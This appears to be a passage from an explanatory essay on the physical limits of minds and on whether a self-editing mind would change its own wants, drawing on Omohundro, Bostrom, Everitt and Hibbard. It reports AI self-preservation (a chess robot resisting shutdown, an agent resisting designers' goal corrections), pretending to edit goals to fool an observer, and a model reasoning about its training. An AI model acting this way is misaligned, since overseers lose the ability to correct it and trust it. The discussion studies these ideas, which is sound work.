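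*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains why erasing information takes energy, using a particle that can be in one of two positions, ZERO or ONE, and has to end up at ZERO. If we know where the particle is, we can move it to ZERO without using any energy overall. We need energy when a single procedure has to work wherever the particle starts. Such a procedure takes the particle to ZERO from either position, but the basic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between the starting states must survive somewhere. Lloyd explains that if it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it goes into the microscopic motion of molecules, as heat.

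Physics sets no minimum on the heat released by an edit that destroys no information. For example, the mind could swap its love of chess with a love of music that it keeps in an archive. Anyone who knew the result could work out exactly what the mind was like before, so the edit is reversible. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps.

However, reversible computing can take a lot of memory. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the example of computations that run fairly quickly in very little memory but may need exponentially more to become reversible. Later researchers found better compromises between time and memory. A mind that made only reversible edits would keep enough information to recover everything it had ever wanted, so it would eventually run out of space and have to erase something.

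Physicists still argue about Landauer's principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews the objections. One is that even reversible operations release at least as much heat as the principle requires for irreversible ones, and another is that irreversible operations need not release any. There is also a proposal for erasing information by expending angular momentum instead of energy. The chess lover can ignore this debate unless its edit takes an enormous number of steps, because the heat per bit is so small.

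### How much a mind can hold, and how fast it can work

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states that the radius and total energy of a complete physical system limit the information it can hold, as long as its own gravity is weak. The formula in *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015), converted into bits, is:

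I ≤ 2πRE / (ħ*c* ln 2)

R is the radius of a sphere around the system, E is its total energy including its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A one-kilogram mind with a volume of one litre would fit in a sphere with a radius of about 6.2 centimetres. Its energy, *mc*², is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The limit is then about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" is a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He estimates its maximum memory at about 10³¹ bits, based on how many states that much matter can be in within that volume. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, so the laptop can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise this total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd does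 not claim that anyone will reach these limits. An ordinary laptop is much slower, partly because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles and unavailable for computing.

Bekenstein's limit is the more controversial of the two. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes counterexamples that arise under some definitions of the energy and radius. For instance, quantum fields confined to a small region can have negative energy, which would make the limit negative, but no system can hold less than zero information. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) say that the version physicists have proved concerns how well one can distinguish a state from empty space. They say the popular reading, that it limits the information in any physical object, "remains folklore rather than established fact". They also describe an unusual quantum resource, the zero-bit, which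 the limit does not constrain unless restrictions apply to both the sender and the receiver.

A mind of 10¹⁵ bits has little reason to care which version is right. Lloyd's laptop would have room for 10¹⁶ such minds.

The limits matter more to a mind that keeps growing. Suber imagines a machine that repeatedly doubles the size of one of its data structures until its hardware can't provide enough memory. If the structure starts at 10¹⁵ bits, it will outgrow Lloyd's laptop at the 54th doubling. The machine could add hardware or move to a larger computer, but Suber says it would still not escape the limit. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates how much memory the whole universe could provide. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his figures as at most 10⁹⁰ bits, with at most 10¹²⁰ operations performed on them so far. The machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ bits at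 the 250th doubling.

Fixed hardware will usually stop a mind long before the laws of physics do. A mind may be free to rewrite every line of its code but have no way to build a memory chip, so it would have to persuade someone else to install one. This is consistent with Deutsch's principle, which is only that the change is possible given the right knowledge and materials, not that the mind can make it alone.

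### Edits that take time to arrive

No signal can travel faster than light, so an edit cannot take effect everywhere in a mind at once. The delay depends on the mind's size:

| Width of the mind | Time for light to cross it | Steps a processor takes meanwhile, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 nanoseconds | About 3 |
| 12,742 kilometres (the Earth's diameter) | 42.5 milliseconds | About 42.5 million |

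The smaller mind can mostly ignore this. In the larger one, the part that decides to replace its love of chess with a love of music may be on the opposite side from the part that looks for opponents. For at least 42.5 milliseconds after the decision, the second part will still love chess and could arrange a game. It might also make a conflicting edit, such as doubling the love of chess that the first part has just deleted, so the mind would need a rule for which edit prevails.

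Reading has the same delay. The planet-sized mind can know the wants on its far side only as they were a moment ago, when the signal left. It could get a consistent picture of itself by keeping every part from changing until all the reports arrived, but it would have to stop all other thinking while it waited.

### Wants that are too large and wants that are hopeless

A mind with 10¹⁵ bits of memory has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can have at most that many sets of wants. There are infinitely many possible programs, so by number, physics rules out nearly all the wants that a program could have.

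The laws of physics rule out some wants, but it is hard to find one that anybody would miss. One example is wanting to hear a particular sequence of 10⁹¹ notes that no rule shorter than the sequence itself would generate. No mind could store this want, because by Lloyd's estimate the whole universe lacks the memory for it. A mind could easily store the want to hear every possible melody of a thousand notes, since a few words describe them all. A mind can even want something too long for its own memory if the details are available elsewhere. For example, it might want to hear everything in a library's catalogue without knowing what the catalogue contains.

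Physics rules out far fewer wants than achievements. The chess lover could give itself a desire to visit a star a hundred light years away and return within a week. It could want to know the position of every particle in its own body, or to compute an uncomputable function. It could also want to run through every possible setting of 400 switches, of which there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations in the whole history of the universe. No physical law forbids these desires, because each needs only a modest amount of memory and some influence on what the mind does. The mind would draw up plans, look for fuel, or start flipping switches, but it would never succeed.

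Suber's growing machine has a want of this kind. It can want a larger memory no matter how much it has. Suber calls the result "unavoidable frustrations of embodiment", which humans also experience.

A mind can want the impossible, even if it can't be disposed to do it, because a want need not be a disposition to bring something about. A planet-sized mind cannot have a reflex that consults its whole memory and answers a chess move within ten milliseconds. But it can want to answer that quickly, in the sense that it keeps trying and counts every slower answer as a failure. People use the word this way when they say that an old man wants to be young again. A mind with write access could delete the states behind a hopeless want if it had a reason to, which the old man cannot do.

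## Would a mind that could edit its wants have a reason to?

A mind with write access could delete any of its wants, including a hopeless one, but it would need a reason to. According to a well-known argument, a mind that loves chess has a good reason to refuse an edit that would make it love music instead, even if the edit is effortless, safe and certain to work.

### Gandhi and the pill

If someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it. He wants people not to be killed, and he can see that if he took the pill, he would probably act on the new desire and more people would die. His concern for those people is reason enough to refuse, even if he takes no pride in his character and sees nothing wrong with changing it.

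The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and we can describe an agent's wants by saying that it tries to make that number as high as possible. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and meets a malicious arsonist, who suggests that it take up burning them. If it did, it would be working against its original goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a milder example, in which someone tries to make a chess robot want to play checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

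This tendency is called goal preservation. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that it applies only to final goals, which an agent has for their own sake. The chess lover may want to study a certain opening only because it hopes to win with it, and it will drop that want when it finds a better opening.

A machine that preserves its goals may still want to change other parts of itself. Omohundro expects intelligent machines to be eager to improve their own code, because a faster algorithm keeps helping for the rest of the machine's existence. A small mistake about its goals would also last that long, so he expects such a machine to study itself carefully before making changes. He doubts that its makers could stop it by making it feel revulsion at changing its own code, because it might build a second machine to do the improved thinking, or add a new layer of software that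 it could change without that revulsion.

### Judging the future by which want?

Suppose the chess lover could replace its love of chess with a love of music. If it keeps its love of chess, it will play 100 games over the next year and hear no music. If it switches, it will play 5 games, to please old friends, and hear 200 pieces of music. Judged by its love of chess, each game is worth one point and everything else is worth nothing, while judged by the love of music, each piece is worth one point and chess is worth nothing.

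Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that such an agent's behavior depends on how it values its future. At each time step in their model, the agent acts in the world and picks the utility function it will have at the next step. Let *u*₁ be its utility function at the start, *u*₂ the one it picks for the second step, and so on. Let *h*₁ be everything that has happened by the end of the first step, and *h*₂ everything by the end of the second. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

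A "hedonistic" agent judges each step by the utility function it will have afterwards:

value = E[*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …]

An "ignorant" agent judges every step by its present utility function. It predicts the future as if its edits would make no difference to how it behaves:

value = E(ignoring edits)[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

A "realistic" agent adds up the same terms, but it foresees that after an edit it will act on its new utility function:

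value = E(foreseeing edits)[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

If we ignore discounting, the chess lover's options score as follows:

| How the mind judges | Keep chess | Switch to music | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the want it will have (hedonistic) | 100 | 200 | Switches |
| By its present want, ignoring the edit's effects (ignorant) | 100 | 100 | Either |
| By its present want, foreseeing those effects (realistic) | 100 | 5 | Keeps chess |

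The hedonistic mind switches only because a piece of music earns as many points as a game, and that rate is arbitrary. If the new love gave a quarter of a point for each piece, switching would score 50 and the mind would keep chess. But a mind that judges this way can also choose how many points its new want gives, so it doesn't need music at all. In the model, no step can score more than 1, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. A utility function that gives 1 to everything reaches this total whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent therefore can't do better than to install it.

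They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug in the interface that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1 by typing a command. After that, it has no reason to play well and may care only about preventing anyone from changing it back.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to editing itself because it expects the same future either way. An ignorant chess lover might switch to a different want on a whim, expecting to still play 100 games, and then play only 5. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent could damage its own circuits without seeing why that matters.

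They prove that if the realistic agent starts by choosing the best action according to *u*₁, every later version of it will also act as well as possible according to *u*₁. If a new version would act worse in some situation that might arise, switching to it would give the agent a lower expected score than leaving itself alone, so the agent will not choose it. The version it does choose is therefore as good as the present one, and the same reasoning applies to each version after that. The theorem doesn't cover how the agent would act in situations it never gets into, and it allows harmless edits, such as ones that speed up the agent's code. The agent needs no special penalty for editing itself, because a bad edit already makes it lose games.

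Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that, to preserve its goals, a mind has to foresee how an edit will affect its behaviour and judge the result by the want it has now.

### Wanting games and wanting to be satisfied

People can be judging by their present wants even when they seem to judge by the want they will have. Someone with expensive tastes may wish he liked cheap wine, because he would then be satisfied more often. He presumably already wants his wants to be met, and liking cheap wine would serve that present want.

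Wireheading is named after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a lever for stimulation and neglected their food. Omohundro's version is a chess robot that counts its wins in a memory cell. If it wants the number in the cell to be as big as possible, it will stop playing and simply raise the number. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) think we should not describe this robot as having given up its goal of winning. In their view, we were wrong about its goal, which had always been to raise the number.

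Whether the chess lover has a reason to switch depends on what it wants now. If it wants to play chess, it should keep that want. If it wants to score highly by whatever standard it has, it should switch, or install a want that anything would satisfy. Everitt and colleagues rule out wants of the second kind by assuming that utility functions don't depend on edits.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes how a machine could want things in the world rather than signals. Hibbard uses himself as an example. He wants his dogs to be happy, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen although he can't see or hear them. He judges how well things are going by his model of the world, and he uses what he observes only to keep that model accurate. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is a film. A chess lover built this way would not be satisfied by a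 false memory of 100 games, and it would want to keep checking whether it was really playing.

### What the proofs assume

Hibbard also proves a version of goal preservation. He considers plans that determine, for every possible history, what the agent does next and which plan it follows afterwards. Such a plan can replace itself with another, but he shows that the best plan never does.

Suppose a mind replaced its best plan, P, with another plan, Q, because Q was strictly better. Then Q would do better than P after some possible observation. But in every situation P already picks the best available combination of an action and a plan to follow next, and Q can only pick from those same combinations. So Q cannot be strictly better than P.

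The result depends on the assumptions that the discount factor stays the same at every step, the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and the agent changes its plan only for a strict improvement.

A mind can have a reason to edit its wants if its preference between two rewards reverses as they get closer. Suppose a chess lover would rather play one game tonight than two tomorrow, but would rather play two games in 31 days than one game in 30. When day 30 comes, it will prefer the one game that night, so its present wants give it a reason to make its future self more patient. This cannot happen to a mind with a constant discount factor of 0.9 a day. It values two games tomorrow at 1.8 and one game tonight at 1, and the ratio is the same a month away, so it prefers to wait for two games in both cases.

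The third assumption is that Hibbard's agent keeps its current plan if the best action leaves it with a choice between plans of equal value. Everitt and colleagues remark that his result therefore holds even for ignorant agents. Every edit looks like a tie to an ignorant agent, so only this tie-breaking rule protects its wants. Their own theorem does not need the rule, since it covers all optimal agents, however they break ties.

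Hibbard compares his conclusion with Schmidhuber's about the self-rewriting Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its current one. Under that rule, the chess lover would have to prove that switching to music would lead to more chess.

These results assume that agents know what their edits will do. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should relax this assumption, but that will probably be hard because it is difficult for an agent to prove things about its successors.

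### Staying away from the concert

The chess lover could also lose its love of chess without editing itself. Suppose that going to concerts for a month would have a 30% chance of making it love music, which would cut its chess from 100 games to 5, as switching would. If it went, it would play an average of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 100 = 71.5 games instead of 100. A mind that cared only about chess would skip the concerts, or would first edit itself so that they couldn't change what it loves.

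Everitt and colleagues see this as a problem for anyone building a machine meant to learn what to value. A realistic machine whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goals. It may even stop exploring its surroundings, because trying things out usually lowers its utility in the short run.

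Few people are like this, because most want more than one thing. If the mind is curious about music and satisfying its curiosity is worth more to it than 28.5 games, it will go to the concerts despite the risk. The woman in Callard's example, who worked at learning to love music, had no single goal that her new love would have threatened.

Some current AI systems show a hint of this concern about their future goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that its developers may train later models on what it does now. In some cases it considers that training might reinforce a bad action, and takes this into account in deciding how to act. The goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it believed its developers wanted, though the same reasoning could protect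 goals they did not want. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of attempts to earn reward during training. This is weak evidence about deliberate editing, because the model was choosing its outputs with a training process run by other people in mind, rather than rewriting its own goals. It also did so only occasionally, and the researchers noticed it while reading transcripts of tests meant for something else.

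### A patron who pays for the change

Goal preservation has a built-in exception. If a mind keeps a want only because keeping it helps satisfy the want, the mind should give it up when doing so would help more.

Suppose the chess lover wants games of chess to be played and does not mind who plays them. A rich patron who wants company at concerts offers to pay for 150 games at the local chess club if the chess lover comes to love music, and for none otherwise.

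| | Keep chess | Switch to music |
|---|---|---|
| Games the mind plays | 100 | 5 |
| Games the patron pays for | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 155 |

The mind's love of chess now gives it a reason to get rid of that love. A realistic agent would make the edit, and so would a Gödel machine that could prove the figures. The edit is worth making only if the patron offers more than 95 games. If the mind is not sure that she will pay for the 150, it should switch only if the chance that she will is above 95/150, or about 63%.

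The mind would do even better by pretending. If it kept its love of chess, played its usual 100 games in secret and went to enough concerts to fool the patron, there would be 250 games in all. So it has a reason to make the edit only if she can tell whether it has. Hibbard's second assumption rules out a patron who can tell, because she is part of the environment and would have to read the mind's program. Everitt and colleagues also rule her out, by assuming that what the agent observes does not depend on its edits.

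The mind should also settle the payment before it switches, because afterwards it will have no interest in the 150 games. If the patron then proposed to spend the money on a better orchestra, the mind, now a music lover, would agree. The patron, meanwhile, worries that the mind may have set a hidden timer to restore its love of chess once the club has been paid.

The billionaire in the toxin puzzle also offered to pay for an attitude. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives less fanciful examples. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might agree to keep only some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. In these cases the system's own goals favour the change, but only because someone else has made the alternatives worse or made an offer when the system was desperate.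 The chess lover, by contrast, could turn the patron down and still have its 100 games.

### When others can see what a mind wants

Miller and colleagues think that most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function meet three conditions:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

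The patron's offer meets all three. More often, though, other agents care about what a mind wants only because it affects what the mind will do.

Miller and colleagues describe a game between an AI and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean. Suppose the AI is the chess lover, and it gains 30 games if Alice is nice. She would be nice in return for a favour that would make it lose 10 games, so it promises her the favour. But once she has been nice, it gains nothing by keeping the promise, so a mind that wanted only chess would break it. Alice can work this out, so she is mean and the mind gains nothing. If it could give itself a strong want to keep its promises, and Alice could see that it had, she would trust it and be nice. It would end up 20 games ahead, so its love of chess alone gives it a reason to add a want that has nothing to do with chess.

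A threat can work in the same way. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show its enemies the change. Taking revenge would set back the agent's other goals, but if its enemies believe it would retaliate, it may never have to.

Reputation can sometimes make such an edit unnecessary. A mind that expects to deal with Alice for years may keep its promises so that she goes on trusting it. Miller and colleagues argue that write access makes reputation less reliable. A mind that has cheated someone can edit itself to become honest and show its new code to its next partner. It therefore loses less by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its reputation.

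How much a mind would change its wants depends on its surroundings. If it is much more powerful than anyone else, it does not need to care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its utility function. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it will probably change some of its wants. If it has thousands of rivals and can barely survive, it may have to give up nearly everything it originally wanted.

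In their story about this last case, an AI that wants only paperclips fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it gives equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity, so that other people will not fear it either. It makes its code easier to read, because people suspect it of pretending, and it gives itself a horror of giving in to blackmail. It also searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have left to turn it back into a pure paperclip maker. By the end it is competing with thousands of other AIs, and paperclips are only a small part of what it wants.

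The story shows how a mind could approve of every edit to its wants and still lose almost all of its original want. This is much like Suber's desire surfing, except that other agents keep changing which wants are advantageous. The mind decides on each edit, but its rivals strongly influence which wants it ends up with.

It is still only a story, and it depends heavily on the third condition. Omohundro warned that the other side has to believe what the agent reveals about its utility function. A mind clever enough to rewrite itself may also be clever enough to write code that only looks honest. If nobody can check, the mind gains nothing by changing its wants and has good reason to pretend that it did.

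### Wants about its own wants

A mind can also have a reason to change its wants when nobody is watching. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include being motivated by certain values, such as compassion. The chess lover might similarly want to be a music lover, as much as it wants 120 games. Switching would then be worth 5 + 120 = 125 to it, and keeping chess would be worth 100. If the second-order want were worth only 80 games, switching would be worth 85, and the mind would keep chess, as we would expect from Suber's remark about the stronger want.

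Omohundro gives a stranger example, a utility function that counts the time during which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The agent can best satisfy this function by replacing it. Omohundro calls the example obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but Frankfurt's reluctant addict is somewhat similar, because he wants to be rid of a desire he has.

Bostrom discusses a more ordinary case, in which someone who does not particularly like children decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake. They may want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which requires coming to love the child. Either way, the change in their wants serves a want they already have.

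In the last case, a mind edits its wants to save memory, which requires neither an audience nor a want about wants. Storing a want takes memory, and a mind may do better without the parts it will never use. Suppose the chess lover wants to hear one piece of music if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can delete the second want to make room for chess openings. Miller and colleagues mention this kind of edit, which doesn't change how the mind will act.

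### Conditional and conflicting wants

Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill because he wants people to live whether or not he goes on wanting them to. Many everyday wants apply only if the person still has them later. Someone who plans to have ice cream tomorrow assumes that she will still feel like it, so her plan has not failed if she wakes up with no appetite for it.

The love of chess could be of either kind. If the mind wants games to be played whether or not it still enjoys them, switching to music would mean 95 fewer of the games it wants. If it wants to play only for as long as it enjoys playing, a future in which it loves music and never plays chess leaves no want unsatisfied. In that case, its love of chess is a reason to look for opponents while the love lasts, but not a reason to keep or lose that love. Goal preservation then doesn't count against switching, and the mind can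 decide based on some other want, such as curiosity or convenience.

This seriously limits how far the argument applies to people, and it is also an objection to describing every mind by a utility function. Such a function gives each outcome a number, so it has to rank a year of loving and playing chess against a year of loving and hearing music. A mind whose love of chess is only conditional may not rank the two.

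Other minds have conflicting rankings. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving from one to the next. If a mind with such a ranking would pay a little for each improvement, someone could keep charging it to switch until it had no money left. Omohundro expects that a machine that examines itself will find and remove such weaknesses, even before anyone has exploited them.

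This mind has a reason to edit its wants, but that reason doesn't determine which edit to make. Reversing any one of the three preferences would make them consistent. Reversing the last puts chess on top, while reversing the first puts music there. The mind can put off the decision for a while if nobody is trying to exploit it. Bostrom makes the same point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that meets no cunning bookmakers and take effort to remove.

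A finding can also lead a mind to change its wants by exposing a conflict between them, without giving it a new want. Suppose the chess lover learns that its noisy late-night games keep its neighbours awake, decides that this is wrong, and deletes its love of chess. If it had not already cared about its neighbours, it would have had no reason to change. It learned that this concern conflicted with its love of chess, and it removed the weaker want.

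Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let even their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know exactly what those goals are. Someone who is unsure what she wants has little reason to resist changes to it, and may reasonably treat a new interest as a discovery about herself. The idealised mind can read all its wants, so it has less reason to let them drift on these grounds, though it would also see if they were vague or conditional.

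### Minds that do not stay as they are

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. On this view, a brilliant mind could care only about counting grains of sand. Miller and colleagues object that in some environments a more intelligent mind will see more reasons to change its goals, so intelligence and goals do not vary independently. They accept that nearly any combination of the two could exist in some environment or other.

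Bostrom himself makes an exception for minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. It would lose its intelligence first, and the desire may last until the mind is too stupid to have it. A mind whose strongest want was to want nothing would delete all its wants, including that one. We would therefore not expect a mind that had been editing itself for a thousand years to have either of these wants along with the intelligence to act on it. It might well love chess, because loving chess gives a mind no reason to stop.

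The AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggests that a mind able to reflect on itself might lose a much more basic concern, the concern for its own survival. In *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012), he describes how a thinking creature comes to wonder whether everything around it is an illusion. It concludes that it can be certain only of its own thinking, and so comes to see itself as separate from the world. He traces both the hardest puzzles about consciousness and people's anxiety about their own extinction to this separation. He draws on Wittgenstein and Buddhist thought to describe a later, "post-reflective" condition, in which a mind no longer draws a deep line between itself and everything else, and whether it will survive is no longer an important question.

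Shanahan finds little reliable evidence that any human has reached the post-reflective condition, and he attributes this to the concern for one's own survival that evolution built into the human brain. He thinks an artificial mind without that history might reach it more easily, especially if it belonged to a society of minds that regularly split and merged. He argues that such a mind would want to reach the condition if it understood it, because a conscious being suffers when its purposes are thwarted, and one that can reflect may hope to be free of suffering altogether.

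This is compatible with goal preservation, because the mind would be acting on its existing want to stop suffering. The change would appeal less to a mind that cares only about chess, which would first consider how many games it would play afterwards. Shanahan does not claim that such a mind would lose its love of chess. Bostrom argues that software which can copy itself and move between machines has little reason to care about any particular body, and may care more about preserving its goals than about preserving itself. A mind could therefore still care about chess after it stopped caring about itself.

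Such a mind might also keep avoiding death. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off, not because it is afraid. A post-reflective chess lover would have the same reason to stay on, though it might be happy to let a copy play in its place. Shanahan sees no reason to expect a mind in this condition to want to modify itself, so the chess lover might make this one large change and never want to make another.
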